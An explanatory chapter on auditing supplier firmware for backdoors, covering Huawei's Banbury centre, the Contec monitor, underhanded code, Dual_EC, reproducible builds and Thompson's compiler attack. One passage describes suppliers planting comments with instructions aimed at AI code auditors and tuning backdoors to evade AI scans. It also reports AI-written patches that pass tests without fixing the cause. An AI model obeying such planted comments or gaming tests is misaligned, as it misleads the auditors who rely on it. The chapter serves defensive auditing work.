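The 2019 report, which covers 2018, describes "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. The centre told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems that year, many of them elementary. Some programs reachable from the public network did not guard against overlong messages, the same gap as in the hypothetical bus unit. Other products came with default passwords. Huawei had secure coding rules and used commercial tools to check its code, but the auditors saw little improvement in what it delivered.

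They also found that the computers Huawei used to build new versions of its software still contained remnants of old ones, and that components with identical version numbers differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings. The company now proposed to spend $2 billion over five years improving its engineering. The board called this an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

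The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) shows that far more vulnerabilities were reported in 2019 than in 2018. The NCSC attributed the rise to the auditors' growing skill and to a few badly written components, and did not think the products had got worse. The most serious flaws were in the equipment that connects homes and offices to the network, and operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action". Huawei introduced another major problem while fixing these flaws, and the NCSC then required it to rewrite the code.

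That report also shows how a supplier can use up an audit team's time without hiding anything. Britain's four operators had five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them. Huawei said all five came from one global product line, but the auditors had no evidence of this and had to analyse the code separately for each operator. A bus operator can avoid some of this work by requiring in the contract that every bus run the same version.

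In the 2021 report, the board credited Huawei with fixing every vulnerability the centre had reported in 2020. Huawei and the operators had also made progress with circuit boards that ran an obsolete operating system, in which a flaw in one program could expose all the others. About a quarter of these still needed replacing or updating. But the board saw "no overall improvement" during 2020 in meeting the NCSC's expectations for engineering quality.

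The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and the board said so in both 2019 and 2020. It attributed them to poor engineering and warned that many different attackers could exploit them. This reading is reasonable, because careless errors turned up across the whole range of products, including places where a spy would have gained nothing from them. But the auditors could not rule out that somebody had planted one of the several hundred flaws, as the NSA did at Crypto AG.

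Telling Huawei about flaws before operators had dealt with them was also risky. From 2012 the centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, because Huawei had to write the fixes. In 2019 it withheld the full details of one flaw of national significance until British operators had dealt with the danger. China's 2021 rule on reporting flaws to the industry ministry has strengthened the case for such delays.

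Huawei argued in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that finding the problems showed the arrangement was working properly, and the oversight board said the same. The operators learned of dangers they would otherwise have missed, and the NCSC understood the equipment well enough to direct repairs in an emergency. But after years of access to the code, the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

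### US sanctions and the British ban

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to supply it. The United States soon added Huawei's British subsidiary, so the Banbury centre, which was part of the subsidiary, had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. On 1 November 2020 Huawei transferred the centre to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, a separate company that was not on the list, though Huawei remained its indirect parent.

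The sanctions also led Huawei to replace American components in its products, and the first modified products reached the auditors in late 2019. The auditors found that reaching the same level of confidence would take much more work on hardware, so they might have to examine fewer products. In May 2020 the US government tightened the sanctions by restricting foreign factories from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some of the resulting equipment.

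On 14 July 2020 the British government announced that operators must stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. The technical argument may not have been the only reason, since the American government had been lobbying for a ban. No one had announced finding a backdoor. A trade dispute between two other countries had made a decade of accumulated knowledge less useful within months, which shows how much an audit depends on a stable product.

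The oversight board published its last report in 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* says the Telegraph attributed the decision to withhold the next one to Nadine Dorries, then the responsible minister. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since ended the board and says "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it. The company that holds the centre still exists, and it filed accounts for 2024 and a routine statement in December 2025, according to company data in CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*. Huawei equipment remains in British networks, but these filings do not show what, if anything, the auditors now examine.

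### States that demand source code

India's camera rules have applied to government purchases since June 2024 and to all new internet-connected models since 9 April 2025. They allow officials to inspect factories abroad and require suppliers to disclose where key components such as chipsets come from, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other*. The rules name no country, but Indian officials were thinking partly of China. One official told Kalra that the exploding pagers in Lebanon had made the tests seem more urgent.

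India's 15 testing laboratories could together handle 28 applications at once, but 342 were pending on 28 May 2025. Testing was complete for 35 of these, only one of which came from a foreign company. The Chinese manufacturer Infinova complained about having to share source code, undergo repeated factory audits, and resubmit cameras for testing after firmware upgrades. Retesting is a burden, but without it a certificate would cover software that the camera no longer runs. Under the rules described in The News Minute's *Explained*, the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua, along with TP-Link, have needed certification to sell connected cameras in India since 1 April 2026.

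The Indian plan for smartphones is much less certain. In January 2026 Reuters reported, based on confidential documents, that India was considering 83 mandatory security standards, including analysis of source code in Indian laboratories and advance notice of major updates (*India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul*, The Star, 2026). The manufacturers' association, MAIT, had told the government that source-code review was "not possible" because of secrecy and privacy. Privacy advocates feared more surveillance, according to Business Recorder's *India's smartphone security proposal faces backlash over privacy concerns* (2026).

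The IT ministry denied that it was considering asking for source code. According to LexisNexis' *No demand for source code, say phone makers* (2026), MAIT then said publicly that a government memorandum of 18 June 2025 had already removed the demand. The amended standard requires an internal test report that leaves out intellectual property but gives the number of vulnerabilities at each level of risk. Smartphones were in any case exempt from the certification scheme during the talks. Oddly, MAIT was still arguing against a source-code requirement months after the memorandum, perhaps because its members were working from the old text. As of January 2026, India had a source-code rule in force for some cameras but not for phones.

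China has occasionally made such demands. Apple says it refused a Chinese request for source code between 2014 and 2016. In 2014 China's banking regulator drew up rules that would have required banks' technology suppliers to file their source code, but it suspended the rules in 2015 after foreign companies and governments protested. China now reviews the security of products that operators of critical infrastructure want to buy. The published rules do not mention source code, but they allow reviewers to ask for any other materials they need. A supplier therefore cannot know in advance whether it will have to show its code.

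Russia has the most systematic tradition of source-code review. Its security agencies examine the code of many products before certifying them for sensitive state systems, and in the 2010s Western companies accepted this to sell there. Many of those companies left after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia then banned state bodies from using foreign software in their important critical infrastructure, starting in January 2025. Russia still requires the review, but few Western suppliers now have a reason to submit to it.

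### Trade agreements that restrict the demands

Suppliers have persuaded many governments to promise each other not to demand access to source code. The main examples are in two trade agreements: the CPTPP, among Pacific countries and, since December 2024, Britain, and the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada. India, China and Russia belong to neither, although China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021.

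Article 14.17 of the CPTPP trade agreement, in force since 2018, bars member countries from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, selling or using another member's software, or products that contain it. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The article also allows source-code terms in commercially negotiated contracts, and lets a government order changes to source code that are needed to comply with its laws.

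The equivalent in the USMCA, Article 19.16, has applied since July 2020 and is broader. It has no exemption for critical infrastructure, and it protects algorithms expressed in the code as well as the code. However, it lets a regulator or court demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal case, with safeguards against disclosure. An authority investigating a series of braking failures could use this exception, but a rule that every imported braking unit must come with its source code would be much harder to defend. The three countries scheduled a joint review of the agreement for July 2026. Even if they do not agree to extend it, it runs until 2036 unless a member withdraws.

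A public transport authority buying buses can still make access to the source code a condition of its tender, because the digital trade chapters of both agreements exclude government procurement. A private bus company can ask for any access it wants, because the treaties bind governments. Both agreements also let members take measures they consider necessary for their essential security. The source-code articles protect only people and companies from member countries, so a Chinese supplier cannot rely on them directly, though it might if a subsidiary in a member country such as Malaysia owned the code.

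The United States did most to promote the restrictions, but its support has weakened. In October 2023 the US trade representative stopped backing a ban on governments demanding source code in negotiations at the World Trade Organization, to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. The text negotiators settled on in July 2024 has no such ban. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems apply, authorities will be able to demand a system's source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have found other tests and documents insufficient.

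### The ArcSight review

Suppliers also object that showing source code to one government can endanger everyone else who uses the product. Yet in October 2017 Reuters reported that one supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), had let a Russian company, Echelon, review the source code of ArcSight, a program HPE then owned, the year before. ArcSight collects activity records from a network and alerts staff to possible attacks, and the Pentagon used it widely. Echelon was working for the Russian agency that certifies software for government use, and HPE wanted to sell ArcSight to Russia's public sector.

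Former American intelligence officials and former ArcSight employees told Reuters that the review could have shown Russia how to keep the program from detecting an attack. The American customers had not known about the review, and their contracts did not require HPE to tell them. HPE said that its own staff had supervised the review at one of its research centres outside Russia, that no code had left the building, and that nothing had compromised its products. Reuters knew of no attack that the review had made possible.

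Supervision of this kind prevents copying, but a reviewer can easily remember a single missing length check. The absence of a known attack is weak reassurance, because investigators can seldom tell where an attacker learned about a flaw. But the flaws were in ArcSight before Echelon reviewed it, and skilled attackers find many such flaws in binaries without seeing the source. How much a review adds to the danger depends on how good the reviewers are and whether they report what they find. Echelon's president said that his company had to tell the Russian government about any vulnerability it found, but only after informing the supplier and getting its permission.

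Safeguards against theft of the code also make a thorough audit harder. Reviewers who can only read the code on a screen, without their own tools or any way to build the program, are less likely to steal it but also less likely to find problems. In Banbury, the two sides reduced this problem by vetting the auditors and securing the building, so the auditors could be given the complete code. This worked because Huawei was willing to accept auditors cleared by the British state, and it would be harder to repeat with a supplier that regards the buyer's government as an enemy.

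Some companies stopped the Russian reviews. Symantec, which makes security software, decided that they posed too great a risk to its other customers. In 2018 Congress required suppliers to tell the Pentagon if certain foreign governments had reviewed the code of products it used, but the Pentagon did not propose a contract clause to carry this out until November 2024. Before it signs a contract, a bus operator can likewise ask which other customers and governments have read the unit's source code and what they reported.

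## Searching source code for hidden functions

Auditors work out which parts of the source code could do the most harm, read those line by line, and search the rest with software, because reading everything would take too long. The code of the driver-assistance unit, including its operating system and libraries, might run to 10 million lines. At perhaps 200 lines of unfamiliar code an hour, a careful reader would need 50,000 hours, or about 28 years at 1,800 hours a year. Twenty-eight people could finish in a year, but by then the supplier would have replaced much of the code.

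### Following outside data through the program

The auditors first list every point where data or commands enter the unit. On the bus these include the camera, the internal network, the mobile link, the socket mechanics plug into, and the clock, since a date can trigger a hidden function. Next they list dangerous operations, such as cancelling a brake command, replacing a stored program, opening a network connection or accepting a password. Then they trace the paths through the code from the entry points to these operations.

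Suppose a remote command puts the unit into "service mode". The auditors follow the command through several functions and find that it sets a marker, which the braking code reads before braking. According to the manual, technicians use service mode to test the brakes in the depot. The auditors look for code that checks whether the bus is standing still. If there is none, anyone with the supplier's access can switch off emergency braking on a moving bus, whatever the programmers intended.

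They also work backwards from the brake command, listing everything that can prevent it. This can uncover a backdoor that needs no outside message, such as a counter that disables braking after 3,000 hours of operation. Some code will not be on any path. It is probably left over from an older product, but a later update could activate it, so the operator should ask the supplier to delete it.

The code that makes braking decisions, installs updates and handles logins might total 20,000 lines. Two auditors can each read that much in 100 hours, and they should read it separately before comparing notes.

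### Static analysis and fuzzing

Static analysis tools examine code without running it and can automate much of the tracing. One common technique labels all incoming data as "tainted" and follows the label through every calculation and function call. If tainted data reaches a dangerous operation without passing a suitable check, the tool reports the path. This works well for finding a missing length check like the one described for the bus unit's firmware.

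Such tools raise false alarms and miss real problems, according to the US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025). They are more precise on source code than on binaries, which is one reason to insist on getting the source code. Some tools cover everything a program could do, so they can establish that a certain kind of error is absent, but they raise more false alarms.

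A bigger difficulty is that someone has to describe a backdoor before the tools can find it. The tools come with rules for common mistakes, but not for "ignores pedestrians after 1 March", because legitimate programs also compare dates and discard doubtful detections. The auditors therefore have to write rules for this product. They might search for every condition under which the unit discards a detection, and for every hard-coded date or network address.

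Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. A modern fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reached, keeps the inputs that reached something new, and varies those further. Fuzzing alarms are reliable because each one reports a failure that happened during a run. But each run follows only one path, and the National Academies note that the number of paths grows at least exponentially with the size of the code. Fuzzers also normally check for crashes, which a well-made backdoor doesn't cause, so testers have to define other failures, such as the unit reporting a person directly ahead but sending no brake command.

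Even then, a fuzzer is unlikely to hit a carefully chosen trigger. If a backdoor opens when a message contains one particular 64-bit number, a fuzzer that tries a million random numbers a second will need about 585,000 years on average to find it. Some tools can instead calculate the number from the comparison in the code. A supplier can prevent this by storing only a hash of the number, which nobody can feasibly reverse if the number is long enough. A human reader could still see the comparison, but it may not look suspicious because ordinary login code also compares hashes.

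### Rice's theorem

Better tools will not remove all of these limits. In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. This means no tool can determine, for every program, whether it contains a function that releases the brakes when it shouldn't.

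The proof starts by assuming that somebody has built a perfect checker, which takes any program and correctly answers whether it will ever release the brakes. Take any other program P and an input x, and write a new program Q that does two things:

1. Run P on x inside a simulation, so that nothing P does can reach the brakes.
2. Release the brakes.

Q reaches the second step only if P finishes. The checker's answer about Q would therefore also show whether P ever finishes on x.

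Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program P and input x, whether P finishes when run on x. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of a program and checks whether that program would finish when given its own text. D runs for ever if the program would finish and stops if it wouldn't. Given its own text, D would finish exactly when it doesn't finish. This contradiction means that neither Turing's checker nor the brake checker can exist.

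The theorem rules out a checker that handles all programs, always answers and never errs, but auditors can use one that sometimes returns "don't know". Such a tool can often prove that a particular program never opens a network connection. Linux uses this kind of checker when users load small programs into its core, and rejects any program it cannot show to be safe, including some harmless ones.

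A bus operator can take the same approach in its contract by treating a "don't know" result from the tool as a failure. The supplier then has to write braking code simple enough for the tool to analyse, for instance with a fixed limit on every loop and no code that loads while the unit is running. Without this requirement, the supplier can benefit from writing code that is hard to analyse.

The theorem applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A real device has a finite number of possible states, so in principle they could all be checked, but a single kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192 states, too many to check one by one.

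### What formal verification proves

Formal verification replaces sampling with mathematical proof. Engineers write a specification, a precise description of what the program should do, and then prove that the code satisfies it in every case the specification covers. A computer can check the proof, so an untrusted supplier can write it and the buyer can check it without taking the supplier's word.

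The method has a good record. In 2005 the French research institute INRIA released CompCert, a compiler whose main stages it had proved correct. The National Academies recount that other researchers later tested compilers on randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream ones. They found only a handful in CompCert, all in parts that the proof did not yet cover. They then tested a later version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong results.

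A proof that the braking program never crashes does not rule out a backdoor. A refinement proof is much stronger, because it shows that the code can do only what its specification allows. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core first presented in 2009, proved this for about 8,700 lines of C code, which took about 20 person-years of work on the proof and its tools. AI models can now write many proofs, which should reduce the labour, but the National Academies warn that the method suits software designed with proof in mind and is hard to apply to old code.

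A buyer still has to read the specification, because the proof shows only that the program matches it. If the specification has service mode disable braking at any speed, the proof will confirm that the program does so. A specification may also misdescribe the hardware or omit timing requirements, so a program could satisfy it and still deliver a brake command two seconds late.

Formal proofs also can't show that an AI model's output is correct. Engineers can prove that the unit brakes whenever the output indicates a person within ten metres. To prove that the output is right, they would need a complete specification of what a person looks like in a camera image, and developers train a model because they can't write that specification.

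### The Contec patient monitor

Auditors may agree on what code does but disagree about whether it is a backdoor. The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese-made patient monitor that displays heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, said in the title of a fact sheet published on 30 January 2025 that the device contained a backdoor.

An outside researcher had reported a different flaw in the monitor and sent CISA some odd network traffic. CISA's analysts examined three versions of the firmware and found a function that switches on the network port and connects to a fixed internet address. The function looks there for a file named "monitor". If the file exists, the device copies everything in the folder containing it over its own programs. The device doesn't check who made the files or record what it has replaced. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains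 a Backdoor* (2025) reports that the address belonged to a university with no apparent connection to the product.

The analysts also attached sensors to a monitor, invented a patient and simulated the address on their own network. The monitor connected as soon as it started and began sending the patient's data, unencrypted, through a port normally used for printers. CISA thought the copying function was very unlikely to be an ordinary update feature because it lacked the usual signature checks and version records. It also noted that suppliers normally direct updates to a named server, and that a numerical address would give whoever wrote a backdoor some deniability.

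The security company Claroty bought a monitor, removed its memory chip and found the same function. But Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concludes that it was most likely an insecure design. Contec's manuals include the address, with instructions for hospitals to assign it to the central monitoring computer on their internal network. Firms that resold the monitor under other names gave the same instructions. On a network set up this way, the data and updates would stay inside the hospital. The mistake was choosing a public internet address instead of one reserved for private networks, so a monitor on a wrongly configured network would try to contact the university. Claroty found no server there offering the files, and could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it booted.

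CISA partly took this into account in its February update, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*. The update kept "backdoor" in a heading but said that the function "could serve as a backdoor". It explained that a user triggers the function by trying to update the device from the menu, and it added the button-press route as a second hidden function.

Claroty's explanation is more convincing. It accounts for the strange address, which the engineers may have picked at random, and a spy would be unlikely to print the address in the manual. The missing security checks could reflect either carelessness or malice. *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025), a warning letter from the FDA, the US medical regulator, describes a June 2025 inspection of Contec's factory. Inspectors found that Contec tested software without first defining what counted as a pass and had not properly applied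 its own risk procedure to the CMS8000. The letter makes no finding about intent.

However, a supplier who wanted a deniable backdoor might build one that looks just like this. The dispute is also partly about what counts as a backdoor. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) defines one as hidden functionality that users are not told about and that can let outsiders bypass security controls. Contec told users about the address, but a hospital that knows its central computer's address may not know that the monitor will accept any program it finds there. The Florida Attorney General's Office has taken action against Contec, alleging that the monitor contained a backdoor and sent patient information to China.

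Hospitals could act without settling the question. Claroty showed in 2022 that an attacker who impersonated the address could take over the monitor and fake a patient's vital signs, so Claroty and CISA both advised hospitals to block the address. Contec's trial fix of December 2024 removed a line that switched on the network port at startup, but left in the suspicious function, which also switched on the port. The patch Contec released in July 2025 removed networking altogether. The FDA knew of no attacks or injuries.

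### Code written to fool a reviewer

Contec's function was easy to spot once somebody looked. A supplier who expects an audit can hide a function much better, as the Underhanded C Contest has shown. Scott Craver of Binghamton University started the contest in 2005 and challenged programmers to write short, readable C programs that pass inspection but secretly misbehave.

The 2008 contest task was to black out part of an image while leaving the hidden part recoverable. John Meacham won with a program for an image format that stores brightness as ordinary text, with 0 for black and 255 for white. His program replaced each digit in the chosen area with a zero, so white became "000" and black became "0". Both display as black, but anyone who opened the file as text could tell them apart by counting zeros and read a blacked-out document.

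The 2015 contest concerned nuclear disarmament. Entrants had to write a function that compared radiation measurements from a warhead with a reference, but that could wrongly report a match. The winner, Linus Åkesson, used a number type called float_t, which was 64 bits long in one of the program's files and 32 bits long in another. The first file stored the measurements, and the second read the same memory at the wrong size and so compared the wrong values. A reviewer who read either file alone would find nothing wrong, and one who noticed the mismatch would probably think it was an honest mistake.

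In 2003, an intruder tried something similar on a real system by adding two lines to a copy of the Linux source code. The lines appeared to test whether the user was the administrator, whose user number is 0. In C, a test for equality needs two equals signs, but the intruder had typed one, so the code made the user the administrator instead. Developers noticed because the copy differed from the official version and nobody had approved the change. Comparing files worked only because the intruder was an outsider and not the supplier.

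Compilers can now warn about a single equals sign in a test, and other tricks are also easy to detect once people know them. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University showed that invisible characters, meant for mixing languages such as English and Arabic, could make code appear to readers in a different order from the one the compiler processes. A simple search finds these characters, but a malicious programmer who has read the research will avoid them and try another trick.

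A method's success at finding accidental flaws is weak evidence that it will find planted ones. Programmers don't choose their mistakes to evade detection, so a method that catches 80% of past mistakes will probably catch a similar share of new ones. But a supplier planting a backdoor can first run the well-known tools on its own code and keep only a backdoor that they miss. Auditors can measure their performance more realistically by having colleagues plant backdoors in a copy of the code and counting how many the auditors find, though the result applies only to backdoors hidden about as well as the ones the colleagues planted.

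Auditors also don't have to prove that anyone acted deliberately, and they usually can't, as with the hundreds of flaws at Banbury. Åkesson's trick depended on using a confusing type name in two files. A contract can forbid confusing constructions whatever the reason for them, so that the supplier has to rewrite the code. If the same "mistake" comes back in a new form, the operator has more reason to be suspicious.

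### Numbers without an explanation

A supplier can also hide a weakness in the long constants that encryption software uses. They look random, and a reader can confirm that the code uses them correctly without knowing whether someone chose them for a hidden purpose.

Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA hid a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Anyone who knows the number e for which P = eQ can predict the generator's future output from a short sample and so work out the keys made with it. Whoever picks the points can pick e first, but it is practically impossible for anyone else to calculate. In 2012, intruders hijacked the generator in the firewall software of the American company Juniper by changing just one constant, Q. Juniper did not announce the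 discovery until 2015.

People therefore had good reason to wonder about another set of constants from the NSA. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published several elliptic curves for digital signatures, which devices like the bus unit can use to check that an update comes from the supplier. Each curve depends on a 20-byte seed, which the NSA supplied "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). A hash function scrambles the seed, and the result determines the curve, so the NSA could not have chosen a particular curve directly. But if it had known of a secret weakness in a few curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

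In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of the company's model Claude where the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves came from. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Claude solved the problem in less than 30 minutes. The seeds came from a standard random number generator started from the computer's clock. The seed of P-256, probably the most widely used of these curves, comes from a run started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC. The employee had not mentioned the popular theory, based on an NSA mathematician's recollection, that the seeds came instead from a joke phrase about giving staff a raise.

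Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing his own version of the procedure and getting the same seeds. About half of the seeds that should have qualified are missing from the published list, and nobody knows why. To allow for this, Valsorda assumed that the NSA could have started the generator at any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 and picked any of the first 16 suitable results. That gives about a billion possibilities, or 2^30, whereas an attack that two cryptographers described in 2017 would have needed about 2^70. Valsorda concludes that the NSA had too little choice to plant a weakness of that kind.

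Any auditor can count the choices a supplier had in setting the constants in its security code. The auditors list the constants, ask the supplier for a procedure that produces each one, and run the procedures themselves. They then work out how many other results the supplier could have obtained by making different reasonable choices. Many designers take digits from a familiar number such as π to show that they have nothing to hide, but they can still choose between π and e, or decide where in the digits to start. An honest supplier may be unable to explain a constant because whoever picked it has left. The operator can then require a constant from a published standard instead.

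### AI models as auditors

AI has largely removed the problem of source code that would take 28 years to read. A model can read and comment on an entire codebase in hours, so the shortage is now of people who can determine which comments are right.

Anthropic at first withheld its model Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April 2026 CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations with access. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters report, cites three unnamed sources who said that by July a CISA team was using Mythos to search government code for flaws. Two of them said the search had found a large number. The severity of the flaws and the amount of code searched are not public, and neither CISA nor Anthropic has commented.

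Tarre (2026), in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code*, quotes a security analyst who asked whether Mythos was scanning the government's own code or code from outside suppliers. The difference matters for audits of untrusted suppliers because a government programmer wants help finding mistakes and will explain what the code should do, while an outside supplier may not want the help or give the explanation.

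The security company Echo gave three AI models the same code from three widely used open-source libraries. The models were Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that, after filtering, the models had 121 different findings between them. Of these, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

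The models rated 55 of the findings as high or critical. When Echo tried to exploit these, the rating proved right for 31 (56%), the attacks worked but did much less harm than the rating implied for 11, and the attacks failed for 13 (24%). Echo used GLM-5.3 to write the test attacks for every model's findings, including GLM-5.3's own, so a few of the 13 may be real flaws that it failed to exploit.

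Nobody knows how many flaws the libraries contain, so these figures do not give a detection rate. But the small overlap suggests that the models missed many flaws. Ecologists use a standard formula to estimate how many species their surveys overlooked from the number seen once and the number seen twice. Applied to the three models, it gives ⅔ × 100² / (2 × 20), or about 167 missed flaws, which would make the total nearly 290. False findings inflate this estimate, because different models are unlikely to invent the same one, so it is only a rough indication.

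Each model ran only once per library and might have produced a different list a second time, so part of the disagreement may be due to chance. Either way, it makes sense for an auditor to run several models, several times each. By Echo's estimate, the Mythos runs cost about $303, the GPT-5.6 Sol runs $30, and the GLM-5.3 runs $22, far less than the salaries of the people who check the findings. Using models from different companies and countries would also make it harder for any one model's supplier to suppress a finding, since its competitors' models would be searching the same code.

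Echo's test involved accidental flaws in code whose developers wanted it to be secure. A supplier hiding a backdoor can buy access to the same models and revise the code until none of them detects it. It can also add comments that give a false but plausible reason for a strange line, or that contain instructions to the AI. Auditors can scan the code with and without comments and compare the findings. Their main advantage is that the supplier can't test its code against models that don't exist yet. An operator with a copy of the code in escrow can scan it again whenever a better model comes out.

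AI models seem to be less dependable at repairing flaws. In 2026 Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six serious, recently disclosed flaws in software such as Chrome and Linux (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change anything else. Both models had a low success rate, even when the researchers varied the instructions and the way the models worked, including giving them a tool that checked their attempts. The patches often blocked some routes to the flaw and left others open, or passed the test without removing the cause.

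The researchers chose flaws that were hard to repair, so the models would probably do better on routine ones, and newer models may have improved. Still, a supplier under pressure to fix a long list of audit findings may well use AI to write the patches. The auditors should treat each patch as new code by repeating the original attack, then tracing every other path to the same dangerous operation.

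## Matching the installed program to the audited source

Even after reading every critical line of the braking code, auditors know little about the unit on the bus until they show that its binary was compiled from that code. The supplier could have given them a clean copy and compiled a different one. An honest supplier can also ship a binary that doesn't match its source if an intruder controls its build computers. This happened in 2020 to SolarWinds, an American company that makes network management software. Intruders left a program on its build computer that replaced one source file with a backdoored version when compiling started, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds' programmers saw clean source throughout, and about 18,000 customers installed the backdoored software.

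### Building the program again

Auditors can rule out such a swap with a reproducible build, which produces an identical binary whenever someone uses the same source and tools. They first take the complete source, including libraries and build scripts, and compute its hash so that nobody can later dispute which version they used. They also record the compiler's exact version, its settings and the build computer's operating system, usually by packing everything into one disk image.

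The auditors then build the program on their own computer with the network disconnected, because a build script that downloads a file would bring in unreviewed code. A second team does the same on separate equipment. If the hashes of the two builds match, an intruder would have had to alter both computers in the same way to affect the result.

The auditors should read the installed binary directly from the memory chip of a delivered unit, because malicious firmware can report the expected hash instead of its own. They also have to allow for legitimate differences. The installed file carries a signature that only the supplier can produce, so they remove it before comparing. Each unit also stores its own serial number and camera calibration, which the auditors check separately for hidden code. The comparison does not cover the chip maker's startup code or the mobile modem's firmware, which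 are usually not in the supplier's source.

Auditors can't check a trained model by repeating its training, because that produces different weights. But suppliers usually convert the finished weights into a format that suits the chip, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that format conversion typically gives identical outputs from identical inputs. The auditors can therefore repeat the conversion on the weights they have examined and compare the result with the file on the bus.

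An operator could avoid the comparison by installing the binary its own auditors built. The supplier would have to sign that binary or let the operator add its own key, and the supplier may refuse to take responsibility for a program it did not compile.

### Why honest builds differ

The first attempt often fails to match even when nobody has tampered with anything. These are the usual causes:

| Cause | Effect on the binary | Remedy |
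|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build tools write the current date and time into the program | Give the tools a fixed date |
| File order | Different computers list the same files in different orders, and the tools join them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Compiler version | Another version chooses different instructions for the same source | Use exactly the same version |
| Folder names | The compiler stores the location of the source files for use in error messages | Build in the same folder or leave the location out |
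| Processor type | Some build scripts detect the computer's processor and adapt the program to it | Name the target processor in the settings |
| Random values | Some tools generate a new random identifier each time | Fix the starting value of the random generator |

If the hashes still differ, auditors can use a program such as diffoscope, which unpacks two files layer by layer and shows their differences in readable form. They can then establish that the binaries are equivalent by explaining every difference, as the Huawei centre in Banbury did for eight builds.

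Auditors can't dismiss a difference just because it is small. At a 2014 conference, the programmers Mike Perry and Seth Schoen discussed a serious flaw in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. Developers had fixed the flaw in 2002. The source had tested whether a number was "greater than" a limit when it should have tested for "greater than or equal to". The vulnerable and repaired binaries differed by a single bit.

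Open-source projects have made good progress with reproducible builds. Debian, a free operating system, has worked on them since 2013, and its tests reproduce well over 90% of its packages. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from 2017 to 2023 versions of Nixpkgs, another large collection. Depending on the version, 69% to 91% of the packages came out identical, and the rate tended to rise over time. Dates in the binaries caused about 15% of the failures.

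Whether a package is reproducible can depend more on the packaging tools than on the software itself. Benedetti and colleagues (2025) tested 4,000 packages from each of six collections that programmers draw on, including npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The share of reproducible packages ranged from almost none in some collections to all in others. Fairly simple changes to the packaging tools and their settings produced very high rates in all six.

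The maintainers of this software want outsiders to be able to repeat their builds. Commercial suppliers rarely let anyone try, so there is no comparable rate for the firmware in buses or hospital monitors. The operator should require repeatable builds in the purchase contract, because a supplier that has not kept its old compilers may be unable to recreate a build three years later.

### Thompson's compiler

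Two teams that use the same compiler can produce identical binaries that both contain a backdoor. Ken Thompson explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, and use the existing binary to compile the next version's source. Information can therefore pass from one binary to the next without being in the source. Thompson began with a harmless example, in which a programmer wants the compiler to accept "\v" as the code for a vertical tab. The existing binary can't translate "\v" yet, so the programmer has to write the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source. After compiling that source once, the programmer can replace the 11 with "\v", because the new binary already contains the number. Every later binary gets the number from its predecessor, although the number no longer appears in the source.

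An attacker can pass on a backdoor in the same way:

1. Add a routine to the compiler's source that checks whether the compiler is working on the login program. If so, it inserts code that accepts a secret password as well as the user's own.
2. Add another routine that checks whether the compiler is working on a compiler. If so, it inserts both routines.
3. Compile this source with the normal compiler, and install the result as the official compiler.
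4. Delete both routines from the source.

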